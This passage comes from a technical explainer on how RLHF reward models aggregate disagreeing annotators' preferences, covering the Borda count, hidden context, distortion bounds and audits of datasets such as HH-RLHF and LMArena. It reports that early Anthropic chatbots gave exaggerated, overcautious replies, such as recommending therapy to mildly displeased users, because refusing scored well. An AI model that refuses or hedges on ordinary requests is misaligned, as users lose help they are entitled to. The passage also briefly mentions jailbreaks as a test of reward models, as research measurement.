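A third response, C, is a plain refusal that gets 1 point for helpfulness and 9 for harmlessness. Its total is 10 for the 60% majority and 19 for the 40% minority. The majority therefore rank the responses A, B, C, and the minority rank them B, C, A. Designers collect labels on all three pairs equally often.

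| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average win rate | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 | 1.24 |
| Response B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 | 1.55 |
| Response C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 | 0 |

Response B now ranks first, although annotators' preferences between A and B have not changed. The fitted scores imply that an annotator would pick B over A 58% of the time, when only 40% do. No three scores can reproduce all three observed win rates, so the fit is a compromise, and B's score rises because every annotator prefers B to the refusal. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) makes the general point that a family of models can explain every individual's choices without containing a model that explains the population's.

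A majority prefers A to each alternative, which makes it what voting theorists call the Condorcet winner. Many people would expect such a response to rank first. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a similar example with five people and three colours. Three like blue best, but red has the most pairwise wins, seven to blue's six, because nobody ranks it last.

### The Borda count theorem

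Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this pattern is general. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects a label but is not part of the reward model's input. An annotator's trade-off weight is one example, and others are the criterion the annotator was using and a passing mistake. The Borda count of a response is its average probability of winning against the alternatives, taken over all the hidden contexts. Under the theorem, for any two responses a and b,

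fitted score of a > fitted score of b exactly when Borda count of a > Borda count of b.

The Borda count is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who promoted an equivalent voting rule in the 18th century. The theorem assumes unlimited labels, pairs that appear equally often, and a reward model that can give each response any score.

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. At the best fit, no small change to a response's score can reduce the loss, so each response's average predicted win rate must equal its average actual one. In the example, the fitted model predicts that A beats B 42% of the time and C 78% of the time. Both predictions are wrong, but their average of 60% is right. A higher score always means a higher predicted average, so the scores must rank the responses by their actual average win rates.

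Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broad acceptability over strong support. Response B is everyone's first or second choice, while A is the last choice of 40%. Critics object that the rule favours bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. On this basis, *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) predicts opposite complaints about RLHF. Majorities may find their strong preferences diluted, and minorities may find rare but important preferences smoothed away. In the sleeping-pill example, the majority's complaint arises with three responses and the minority's with two.

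### When the ranking matches average utility

Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that the fitted ranking sometimes matches the ranking by average utility. A response's utility to a particular person differs from its average utility by some amount. The two rankings match if these differences are independent from one response to the next and follow the same well-behaved distribution, such as a normal one.

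Differences in k break this condition. The average k in the example is 1.4, so someone with a k of 2 values A at 3 points more than average (0.6 × 5) and B at 4.8 points more (0.6 × 8). These gaps are larger for more harmless responses, and they are correlated because they come from the same person's k.

When the condition fails, a fitted ranking can differ from the average-utility ranking even if, in every pair, most annotators prefer the response with the higher average. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no deterministic algorithm can recover the average-utility ranking in every case, even from unlimited comparisons.

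They also explain that the Borda count is equivalent to replacing each person's utility for a response with its percentile among the available responses, then averaging the percentiles across people. A response that one person desperately needs can therefore count the same as one that another person mildly prefers, if each is at the top of that person's list. In a hypothetical case, most users of a college-admissions chatbot come from well-off families and slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. The reward model learns to score this information low, although it matters a great deal to the students who need it. The researchers acknowledge that giving extreme preferences less weight can also be an advantage, since catering to a few people with the most extreme views could be dangerous.

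*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an example in which each person's choices follow their own Bradley–Terry model. Suppose 70% of people value response A 1 point above response B, and 30% value it 10 points below. The first group picks A 73% of the time and the second almost never does, so A gets about 51% of the labels. The reward model therefore scores A higher, even though its average utility is 2.3 points lower. Once someone is nearly certain to choose a response, caring about it more has almost no effect on the label. The paper also shows that, under some assumptions about the data, standard fitting gives the most weight to people whose choices are least predictable.

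Their remedy replaces the usual loss with one that depends only on which response scores higher, not by how much. This recovers the order of average utility if people's differences from the average are symmetric, meaning that equal deviations in either direction are equally common. In simulations with AI personas modelled on real people, it reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%. It would not help with the original sleeping-pill pair if we measure value in helpfulness points. A 60/40 split between weights of 1 and 2 isn't symmetric, and the new loss would choose A, as the majority does.

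### Which responses are in the pool

The Borda count of a response depends on which responses it is compared with. If designers draw both responses in each comparison at random from a pool of A's, B's and refusals, the preferences in the table give B a higher count than A when refusals make up more than a fifth of the pool, and a lower count when they make up less. A language model that often refuses will therefore produce training data that favours B, even if annotators' values stay the same.

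Halpern and colleagues discuss a version of this problem in which the pool contains near-duplicates. A language model may phrase one answer in a dozen ways and another in only two, and the number of versions can then affect the scores of unrelated responses. One proposed correction gives less weight to responses that closely resemble many others. Designers then have to make another judgement, about how to measure similarity.

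Annotators who understand the rule can exploit it. In the three-response example, the 60% who like A best could falsely label the refusal as better than B. If just over a third of them did this, B's average win rate would fall below 0.6 and A would come first. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that RLHF gives annotators an incentive to misreport their preferences, a known weakness of Borda voting. The manipulation would be hard to detect, since some people sincerely prefer refusals.

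Real reward models depart from the theorem in another way. They calculate every score from the same parameters, so raising the score of one response also changes the scores of others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof, by Ge and others, that this can reverse even a unanimous preference. The proof covers reward models that add up fixed features of a response, and a later result extends it to richer models. If most of the labels push the parameters in one direction, the best overall fit may misrank a pair on which everyone agrees. Reweighting the loss can prevent this, according to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026).

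Verhoeven and colleagues found that whether their reward model predicted a choice correctly in the PRISM data depended most on which language model had written each response. The reward model also memorised pairs on which people had a clear preference, although learning the contested pairs would have been more useful. So when annotators disagree, the scores may partly reflect writing style, even if the annotators disagreed about something else.

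### Training on helpfulness and harmlessness together

Mixing two criteria in one dataset creates the same difficulty as mixing two kinds of annotator, because the reward model's input doesn't include the criterion behind each label. In Anthropic's 2022 project, Bai and colleagues deliberately mixed criteria. They trained reward models on 42,000 comparisons each, varying the share of helpfulness data from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. Models trained on only one kind of data did worse than chance on the other, but a mixture could work for both.

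They also tried weighting errors on harmlessness labels up to ten times as heavily as errors on helpfulness labels. The heaviest weighting reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% for their smallest model, but by only 1.5% for the largest. Unlike k, which it resembles, this weight only matters when the reward model has to lose accuracy on one kind of label to gain it on the other. A model that can identify which criterion applies may predict both kinds well.

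Bai and colleagues suspect that their models did something like this, first sorting the prompts and then scoring the responses accordingly. A request for help with a bank robbery clearly belongs to the harmlessness data. The sleeping-pill question is harder to place because it could appear in either dataset, and the text doesn't show whether the annotator's k was 1 or 2.

During tuning, the mixture led many early versions of Anthropic's chatbot to give the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive question. For example, they recommended therapy to users who expressed the slightest displeasure. The researchers concluded that they had pushed too far on harmlessness and not far enough on helpfulness. Refusing earns a high harmlessness score and is easier to learn than being helpful.

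The labelling task had made this worse. Because crowdworkers on the harmlessness task picked the worse reply, their labels showed what to avoid but not what an excellent answer to a harmful request would look like. The researchers would have liked the chatbot to explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it. They partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in tuning, which in effect adjusted the balance between the criteria after the annotators had finished.

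### Predicting a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues used Anthropic's data to test a method for detecting hidden context, which they call distributional preference learning. Instead of a single score, their reward model gives each response a distribution of scores, which should be wide when the response's value depends on who is judging or by which criterion. In one version, the model predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response, and the probability that a beats b is

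Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²)),

where Φ converts a standardised gap into a probability under the normal distribution. The other version assigns probabilities to a fixed list of possible scores.

To summarise a whole dataset, they calculate r², the share of the variation in scores that the text of the responses accounts for. The rest comes from hidden context. The first version gave an r² of 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. The second gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The two versions give different estimates of hidden context, but both estimates are highest for the combined data, even though neither version had information about which labels came from which task.

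The researchers also examined jailbreaks, prompts that trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. For each one, they compared the scores of a harmful response and a safe one. Many jailbreaks make helpfulness conflict with harmlessness, so a reward model that has blended the two may score the harmful response higher. The last two rows of the table use a cautious score, the 1st percentile of the predicted distribution.

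| Reward model | Training data | Harmful response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and standard deviation | Combined | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| List of scores | Combined | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Mean and standard deviation, cautious | Combined | 20.3% | 66.4% |
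| List of scores, cautious | Combined | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from the cautious score. Without it, both new models did worse on jailbreaks than the ordinary reward model. The test measured only how reward models score pairs of responses, so the effect on a chatbot tuned with them has to be inferred.

A cautious score penalises any response that does badly on one criterion, so it doesn't always favour the safer response. In the sleeping-pill example, if the helpfulness and harmlessness scores share a scale, the lower of the two is 5 for response A, 4 for B and 1 for the refusal, so a cautious score would favour A. Designers who use it are choosing a rule for resolving the disagreement, just as they do when they average the scores.

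Fang and colleagues point out that, in the version with means and standard deviations, pairwise labels can't determine the absolute uncertainty of a response. Doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, as does adding the same number to every mean. Neither change affects r², which is a ratio, so the comparison between datasets still holds. To set the scale, they add two rough labels for each response, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and a high one. This improved results on four datasets, but the extra labels came from other reward models and AI judges, whose weighting of the criteria would affect the result.

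### How much average utility can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, asked how badly a training method can serve users on average. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 3 means that users could get only a third of the best achievable average utility.

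They assume that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that each person chooses according to their own Bradley–Terry model:

P(person chooses a over b) = σ(β × (utility of a − utility of b)).

The parameter β measures how reliably people choose what they value more. When β is 5, someone who values one response at 1 and the other at 0 picks the first 99.3% of the time. The bounds hold even with unlimited labels, so collecting more data of the same kind cannot remove the loss they describe.

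| Method | No limit on changing the starting model | With a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, with one label per person | At least about β/2 | At least about β/2 |
| RLHF | At least about β, at most on the order of β² | Can grow exponentially with β |
| Nash learning from human feedback | About β/2 | About β/2 |

The approximations are for large β. The first bound is exactly (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)), which is 2.53 when β is 5. It is nearly reached when about 20% of people value one special response at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 80% value the special response at 0 and everything else at 0.1. With β at 5, the labels split evenly on every pair of responses, because the minority's strong preference offsets the majority's weak one. The special response has an average utility of about 0.20 and the others about 0.08, but it can't be identified from the labels.

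RLHF can do worse because it reduces the comparisons to one score per response. In the example that Gölz and colleagues use for exponential distortion, nearly all the comparisons involve one of three responses, a popular one that the starting model hardly ever produces. The fitted scores describe that response well and the other two badly. The limit on how far training can change the model then forces a choice between those two. The example depends on a large mismatch between the responses people compare and those the starting model produces. In practice, designers often take the compared responses from a version of the model they are training. We don't yet know whether the loss can be as severe without the mismatch.

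Nash learning from human feedback looks for a model whose responses people would prefer at least half the time, on average, to those of any other model within the limit. It doesn't use scores. If majority preferences form a cycle, the resulting model mixes several responses. In the three-response example it would always give A, which beats both alternatives, and adding more refusals would make no difference. A has a slightly lower average utility than B, measured in helpfulness points, so the method with the best worst-case guarantee need not give the best result in a particular case.

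The bounds describe worst cases for a single prompt, so they don't show how much utility real chatbots lose. They also put everyone's utility on the same scale from 0 to 1, which again assumes that scores are comparable between people.

The information problem is easier to solve when designers know which labels came from the same person. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under certain conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to work out how preferences vary across the population, while one is not. Two choices can place an annotator's k between 0.67 and 1.33 only if designers know that the same person made both. Most annotators label far more than two pairs, so designers may only need to keep a record of who made each label.

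### When disagreement is mostly noise

The usual defence of pooling labels is that annotators are trying to report the same thing and sometimes get it wrong. If so, a 60/40 split means A is slightly better than B and the difference is hard to see. The condition for the fitted ranking to match average utility is then plausible, because a person's error on one response has little to do with their error on another. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that these methods have worked well on tasks where people largely agree. Many ordinary requests are probably like this, such as correcting a paragraph or explaining how a pump works.

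Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, defend standard practice differently. They point out that designers usually collect only one label for each pair, so the recorded preference is always 100% to 0%. They prove that a reward model fitted to such data gives the Condorcet winner, if there is one, the highest score. When several people label a pair, designers can get the same guarantee by recording only the majority's choice, which many already do. The reward model then ranks responses by how many majority contests they win, a voting method called the Copeland rule. In the example with a refusal, it would put A first.

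With one label per pair, however, the "majority" is a single person. Suppose a different annotator, drawn at random from the 60/40 population, labels each of the three pairs. There is a 36% chance that A wins both its comparisons and a 40% chance that B does. In the remaining 24% of cases the labels form a cycle, with A over B, B over C and C over A. The proof guarantees that the reward model agrees with the recorded labels, but here those labels are more likely to favour B than A, the response most people prefer. A reward model also learns from many similar prompts, so single labels on similar pairs may combine much as many labels on one pair would, and the Borda count may apply again.

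Recording majority votes solves that problem, but the reward model then learns nothing about a minority who weigh the trade-off differently. Xiao and colleagues find that RLHF fails a test they call group preference matching, which requires a model's mix of responses to treat subgroups fairly.

Designers can check how much of the disagreement is noise by asking people to label the same pairs twice. If everyone has the same chance of choosing response A, two people will agree with each other as often as one person agrees with their own earlier answer. With a 60% chance of choosing A, both rates are 52% (0.6² + 0.4²). If instead 60% of people always choose A and 40% always choose B, two people still agree 52% of the time, but each person agrees with themselves every time. For any pair, self-agreement exceeds agreement between people by twice the variance in people's chances of choosing A, provided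 they don't remember their first answer. A gap near zero supports treating the disagreement as noise, and a large one means that people consistently want different things and the reward model's scores favor some of them over others.

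## Recovering the priorities hidden in a finished dataset

Most published datasets contain only prompts, pairs of responses and labels, without the scores for each criterion that an analyst would need to estimate a trade-off weight. The analyst can't question the annotators either. A language model can fill part of the gap by judging the responses on one criterion at a time, so that the analyst can check which of those judgements the labels tend to agree with.

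### Sorting pairs by principle

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, did this with 21 principles from the initial list used in Collective Constitutional AI. The list includes "be helpful", "avoid harm", "protect free speech" and "reject conspiracy theories". For every pair and every principle, OpenAI's GPT-4o read the prompt and both responses and picked the response that followed the principle better, or neither. The researchers asked each question twice, once with the responses in each order, and left out the few cases where the order changed the answer.

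Each pair then falls into one of three groups:

- Consensus: at least one principle favours a response, and no principle favours the other.
- Conflict: at least two principles favour different responses.
- Indifference: no principle favours either response.

The sleeping-pill pair would probably be a conflict. "Be helpful" favours response A, which explains how to come off the pill, while "avoid professional advice" favours response B, which mostly urges the user to see a doctor.

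When the principles agree on which response is better, the annotator has nothing to decide. Buyl and colleagues therefore call a label that goes against such a consensus "arbitrary", and count how often this happens. When the principles conflict, the annotator has to side with some against others, so these pairs contain the information about priorities.

Suppose an auditor's list includes "refer to experts", and this principle and "be helpful" favour different responses in 200 pairs. Annotators chose the response that refers the user to an expert in 150 of them. The supremacy of "refer to experts" over "be helpful" is the share it won, 150/200 = 0.75. To put all the principles on one scale, Buyl and colleagues give each a priority weight w and reuse the logistic formula from the Bradley–Terry model, with principles in place of responses:

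supremacy of c over d ≈ σ(w(c) − w(d)).

A supremacy of 0.75 corresponds to a gap of ln(0.75/0.25) = ln 3, or about 1.10. With only 200 conflicts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.78 to 1.42.

With more than two principles, the weights have to fit many such shares at once. If "be helpful" wins 60% of its conflicts with "be obedient", the gap between their weights is ln 1.5, or 0.41. Adding the gap of 1.10 between "refer to experts" and "be helpful" gives a predicted share of σ(1.10 + 0.41), or about 82%, for "refer to experts" over "be obedient". If the actual share is 60%, no weights can reproduce all three shares, and the fitted weights are a compromise in which more frequent conflicts count for more.

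A priority weight differs from the trade-off weight k because it is based on a count, which ignores how much more helpful or harmless a response is. Suppose every annotator has a k of 1.5 and therefore picks the safer response whenever a conflict pair's threshold is below 1.5. If 75% of the conflict pairs in one dataset have thresholds below 1.5, harmlessness has a supremacy of 0.75 over helpfulness. If only 40% do in a second dataset, its supremacy there is 0.40. An auditor would conclude that safety took priority in the first dataset and helpfulness in the second, though the same people labelled both with the same values.

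### What the labels on two datasets favoured

Buyl and colleagues audited 2,354 pairs from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, the public release of Anthropic's 2022 comparisons, and 16,422 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset from Peking University. The principles conflicted in about 15% to 20% of the pairs. In the rest, they either agreed or all favoured neither response.

In HH-RLHF, annotators gave the highest priority to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty, although no principle prevailed every time it conflicted with another. Helpfulness, obedience and protecting free speech ranked near the bottom, as one would expect from people comparing replies for harm.

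The researchers also treated reward models and language models as annotators. They trained reward models on each dataset, used the reward models to tune two small language models, and asked the language models which response in each pair was better. They compared priorities by calculating a discrepancy, the share of pairs of principles that a model ranks in the opposite order from the human labels. The discrepancy is 0% for identical rankings, about 50% on average for unrelated ones, and 100% for reversed ones.

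| Source of the choices | HH-RLHF: against a consensus | HH-RLHF: discrepancy | PKU-SafeRLHF: against a consensus | PKU-SafeRLHF: discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 28.9% | – | 14.4% | – |
| Reward model based on Llama 3 8B | 21.8% | 14.3% | 13.6% | 15.9% |
| Reward model based on Mistral 7B | 22.9% | 20.5% | 13.1% | 16.1% |
| Llama 3 8B before tuning | 66.1% | 69.0% | 48.2% | 51.3% |
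| Llama 3 8B after tuning | 67.3% | 71.2% | 50.3% | 51.9% |
| Mistral 7B before tuning | 8.0% | 39.1% | 58.7% | 42.3% |
| Mistral 7B after tuning | 9.1% | 43.9% | 60.1% | 48.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 35.1% | 0.9% | 25.1% |

The reward models' priorities were fairly close to the annotators'. The 21 principles form 210 pairs, so a discrepancy of 14.3% means that about 30 pairs are in a different order. The reward models also went against a consensus less often than the annotators did, perhaps because some of the annotators' labels were individual mistakes that cancelled out when the models were trained on them.

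The tuned language models were much further from human priorities, and Buyl and colleagues conclude that RLHF may not be enough to pass those priorities on. However, the models were already far from human priorities before tuning, and the changes are within the margin of error. The test also asked the models to judge two finished responses, whereas tuning directly trains what a model writes. Llama went against a consensus on HH-RLHF about two-thirds of the time, which is worse than chance, so it may have just been bad at this kind of question. A model could write responses that reflect the annotators' priorities and still fail the test.

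### How arbitrary the labels were

The word "arbitrary" overstates the evidence. A single principle can create a consensus if the other 20 favour neither reply. Anthropic's crowdworkers on the harmlessness task were picking the more harmful reply, so if two replies were equally harmless and one was more useful, they had no reason to favour the useful one. "Be helpful" would still create a consensus for it, and if the crowdworkers chose at random, the audit would count half of their choices as arbitrary. If annotators chose at random on 58% of the consensus pairs and followed the consensus on the rest, the audit would produce the 28.9% arbitrariness rate that Buyl and colleagues found.

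For comparison, Anthropic's researchers disagreed with the crowdworkers on about 37% of the pairs they checked. In PKU-SafeRLHF, which has separate labels for helpfulness and safety, the helpfulness labels went against a consensus in 20.0% of cases and the safety labels in 14.0%. The difference makes sense if most of the principles concern harm.

### The judge and the list

The audit's main weakness is that one language model, GPT-4o, decided what every principle implied. It almost never went against a consensus because the consensus consisted of its own judgements. Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that there is a risk of a feedback loop and that applying even one principle, such as "reject cruelty", can take discretion.

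One of their examples shows how this could distort the priorities. A user asks whether people are still trying to convict Trump for inciting a riot. One reply says the question is too broad to answer, and the other says that the Department of Justice is suing him. GPT-4o judged that the evasive reply better followed "reject conspiracy theories". That judgement is defensible, but another judge might have called the principle irrelevant. The annotator preferred the evasive reply, so the verdict counted as a win for "reject conspiracy theories", which ended up among the top priorities.

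The annotators also never saw the 21 principles. The audit assigns annotators a priority for "respect non-Western views" whether or not any of them thought about it. It also spreads credit across principles that usually favour the same response, so if annotators cared only about cruelty, "respect human rights" could also rank highly.

The figure of 15% to 20% for conflicts depends on the list of principles as well as the judge and the dataset. One of the 21 principles puts the common good above individual preferences, and another puts individual liberty above collective welfare, so they are likely to conflict on any pair where both apply. Buyl and colleagues note that adding principles tends to turn indifference into consensus or conflict, while making principles more specific tends to do the reverse.

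Finally, the method treats everyone who labelled a dataset as one annotator. A supremacy of 0.6 could therefore reflect either a mild preference that everyone shares or a 60/40 split between people with firm and opposite priorities. The gap between two scores in a reward model is ambiguous in the same way.

### Learning the criteria from the responses

An auditor who uses a fixed list of priorities can't discover one that isn't on it. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, avoid this by first looking for how the responses in a dataset differ, then checking which differences predict the labels.

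1. Software converts each response into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one embedding in the pair from the other. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct these differences from 32 features, using only about four for each pair. This limit encourages each feature to capture one recognisable kind of difference.
2. GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is especially strong and describes what distinguishes the responses, for example "refuses user's request". To test the description, a smaller model uses it to judge 300 other pairs. The researchers keep the feature only if those judgements correlate significantly with its values.
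3. A logistic regression estimates how each feature affects the chance that a response wins, after adjusting for the difference in length.

The first two steps do not use the labels. They reveal what the researchers call measurable preferences, the differences between responses that a dataset would let annotators express a view on. The third step reveals expressed preferences, the differences that predict what annotators chose. A designer can therefore run the first two steps before paying for any labels and check whether the responses vary in the ways that matter.

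PRISM and Community Alignment both asked people to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and varied in style, tone and whether they engaged with the question at all. Community Alignment had one model write four responses with diverse values, and these varied more in content, such as whether they stressed social justice or took an optimistic view.

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. The datasets were PRISM, Community Alignment, HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF, votes from LMArena (a website, formerly called Chatbot Arena, where people compare anonymous chatbots), upvotes on Reddit comments, and a mixture used to train the open Tulu 3 models. The table gives some of the results. A change of −31 points means that a response with the feature is 31 percentage points less likely to win than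 an equally long response without it.

| Dataset | Feature of a response | Change in chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| LMArena | Avoids sexual or intimate descriptions | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering | −14 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
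| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Community Alignment | Suggests practical steps over changes of mindset | +17 |
| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance | +10 |

The priorities differ between datasets. Annotators for HH-RLHF preferred replies that refused violent or illegal requests, but LMArena's users voted heavily against refusals. Flippant jokes helped a response on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. Developers often combine such datasets to train one model, and Movva and colleagues warn that the conflicting preferences may cancel out or affect the model in unexpected ways.

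The features explain only part of the annotators' behaviour. On average, they achieved about two-thirds of an ordinary reward model's improvement over chance in predicting labels. The share was 93% for LMArena but only 30% for Anthropic's HH-RLHF, so the features miss most of what a reward model can learn from HH-RLHF. One reason may be that the method examines only the responses. Urging the user to see a doctor might help a response to a question about sleeping pills and hurt one about stretching before a run, and the regression would average the two effects. When the researchers let the effect of a response depend on its prompt, predictions improved slightly for HH-RLHF but hardly at all on average.

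Because Community Alignment records who made each label, Movva and colleagues could also estimate effects for individual annotators. Most preferred lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. An audit of the pooled labels would show only the overall preference for lists.

### Changing the labels on LMArena

Movva and colleagues looked at the LMArena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest. In these pairs, one response correctly refused a toxic request, and the other often complied. Users overwhelmingly voted against the refusal, which could explain an earlier finding that training on LMArena's data makes models less safe.

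The researchers then reversed the labels on up to 1,000 of these pairs and retrained a small reward model. On the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a standard test for reward models, accuracy rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. Guessing would score 25%, so the original model had learned to favour unsafe responses. Accuracy in other areas, such as maths and following instructions, did not change significantly.

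The same correction changes LMArena's chatbot rankings, which are calculated from the votes. After the researchers reversed the 1,000 labels, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points on the site's Elo scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Whether reversing labels counts as cleaning the data depends on the annotators' role. If the annotators were standing in for the designers, the designers can correct labels they disagree with. If the labels were evidence of what users want, they were probably accurate, and reversing them makes the evidence worse. Designers have good reasons not to give users everything they ask for, since doing so may harm other people, but they are then replacing the annotators' priorities with their own. A higher safety score shows only that the reward model now agrees with the designers of the test. The audit identifies which labels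 changed and why, so readers can see this decision.

### Compressing labels into a constitution

In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) also look for criteria without a fixed list, but they start from the labels. Constitutional AI uses written principles to guide a model's choices. The inverse problem is to find a short list of principles that would lead a model to make the choices already in a dataset.

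A language model reads labelled pairs and suggests principles that could explain each choice, such as "select the more polite output". Software groups similar suggestions and keeps one from each group. The model then applies each remaining principle to the pairs, and the researchers discard those that predict labels badly or apply to less than 10% of the data. The best of the rest form the constitution. To check it, a model labels pairs using only the constitution, and the researchers count how many of the original labels it reproduces.

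Testing whether a constitution helps a model reproduce the labels works best when the labels are unusual. Findeis and colleagues reversed the labels in a dataset of ordinary human preferences, derived a constitution from 65 pairs and tested it on 65 others. GPT-4o matched 27% of the reversed labels without the constitution and 66% with it. On the original labels, the constitution made little difference, because GPT-4o already tended to choose what people chose. A high score on ordinary data doesn't show that the constitution captured the annotators' priorities, since the model might have done as well without it.

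Movva and colleagues compared their method with Inverse Constitutional AI on five datasets, taking each method's ten strongest features or principles per dataset. They found that 43 of their 50 features significantly predicted labels when considered alongside the others from the same method, compared with 28 of the 50 principles from Inverse Constitutional AI. The principles also did not reflect the votes against refusals on LMArena. They tended to be broader than the features, such as answering the question with specifics. Some predicted labels that the features did not, so an auditor could reasonably use both methods.

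### Measuring a fixed set of traits

Two of the researchers behind Inverse Constitutional AI later led the development of a toolkit that makes datasets easier to compare. As Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, describe it, the toolkit tests 40 preset traits by default, such as "is more polite" and "refuses to answer the question", though auditors can add their own or generate new ones. An AI judge decides which response in each pair shows more of a trait, and the toolkit compares these decisions with the human labels:

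strength = (2 × agreement − 1) × relevance.

Relevance is the share of pairs where the trait applies, and agreement is the share of those pairs whose label matches the trait. The term in brackets is Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, with chance agreement set at 50%.

Multiplying by relevance can make a strong preference look weak. On a sample of Chatbot Arena data, refusing to answer had a strength of only −0.05. A trait that applies to 10% of pairs and belongs to the losing response in 75% of them would get the same score, since (2 × 0.25 − 1) × 0.1 = −0.05. Strength therefore measures how much a trait matters across a whole dataset. The estimates by Movva and colleagues measure how much it matters when it is present, which is what a designer worried about rare but dangerous requests needs to know.

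The toolkit's results also depend on the AI judge. Two members of the research team checked ten traits on 101 pairs. When both they and the judge considered a trait relevant, they picked the same response as the judge 88% of the time on average, but only 64% of the time for factual accuracy. In a separate test on responses from ten chatbots, the researchers replaced the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with Claude Haiku 4.5. The two judges almost always agreed on the direction of a clear difference, but sometimes disagreed widely on its size. One gave a strength of 0.03 for how much more casually GPT-5.1 wrote than GPT-4o, while the other gave 0.63. The audit by Buyl and colleagues relies on a single judge, so it could have similar errors.

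### Predicting a label and explaining it

All four audits find criteria that predict labels, but this doesn't show that annotators chose responses for those reasons. Suppose annotators always choose the more accurate of two responses and ignore confidence. If the more accurate response is also more confident in 80% of pairs, confidence will predict 80% of the labels. An auditor who measures only confidence will report a strong preference for it.

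Including both confidence and accuracy in a regression would separate their effects if the auditor could measure accuracy well. But if the AI judge often misjudges accuracy, confidence will still predict labels because it indicates which response was really more accurate. This is a realistic worry in the Chatbot Arena data, where Gemini often disagreed with people about accuracy. It also tended to judge the responses it considered more accurate to be more confident, longer and better structured.

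Different descriptions can also fit the same labels. Findeis and colleagues found that PRISM's annotators chose the response that "emphasizes neutrality over providing information" in 58% of the pairs where this applied. Movva and colleagues found that the same annotators disliked responses that declined to give an opinion, and liked substantive answers about abortion. The findings are compatible if people wanted balanced answers with some content, but someone who read only one audit could get a different idea of their priorities than someone who read only the other. Findeis and colleagues warn that having several possible explanations is especially risky when auditors compare demographic groups, because a malicious reader could pick whichever one supports a prejudice.

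Annotators' written explanations provide some independent evidence. Some Community Alignment annotators explained why they had preferred a response, and Movva and colleagues compared 5,000 of these explanations with the features their method had found. Annotators mentioned at least one of the four most active features in 60.4% of the explanations, compared with 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive features. So the features often concern things that annotators noticed. But any mention of a feature's subject counted as a match, whether the annotator saw it as a strength or a weakness. People can also give plausible reasons for choices they never made, as Wu's experiment with swapped responses showed.

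To find out whether a feature caused a choice, an auditor would have to change that feature and keep everything else the same. For the sleeping-pill pair, the auditor could add A's guidance to response B and keep B's advice to see a doctor. If new annotators then preferred B, the original annotators had probably rejected it because it lacked the guidance, not because it referred the user to a doctor.

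Movva and colleagues point out that a reward model can learn a feature that had no influence on the annotators, so designers who only want to predict what the model will learn may not need to know why annotators chose as they did. In Community Alignment, for example, annotators were much less likely to choose responses that mentioned sustainability. About three-quarters of them placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, so the researchers doubt that most were hostile to environmental concerns and think sustainability was irrelevant to many of the prompts. When one user wanted ideas for a formal outfit, the rejected response recommended renting or buying second-hand to protect the environment. Values may still have played some part, since the size of the effect varied with annotators' politics. Either way, a reward model trained on these labels could learn to give lower scores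 to any mention of sustainability, even in answers to people who ask about it.

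## Splitting the verdict into separate judgements

An auditor who wants to know why one response won has to infer the reason from patterns in thousands of labels. Designers could spare auditors some of this work by asking narrower questions, such as which response is safer and which is more useful, and combining the answers later. Coyne's separate pipelines are one version of this idea. Researchers have tried several others since 2022, which differ mainly in who combines the answers and by what rule.

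### A reward and a cost

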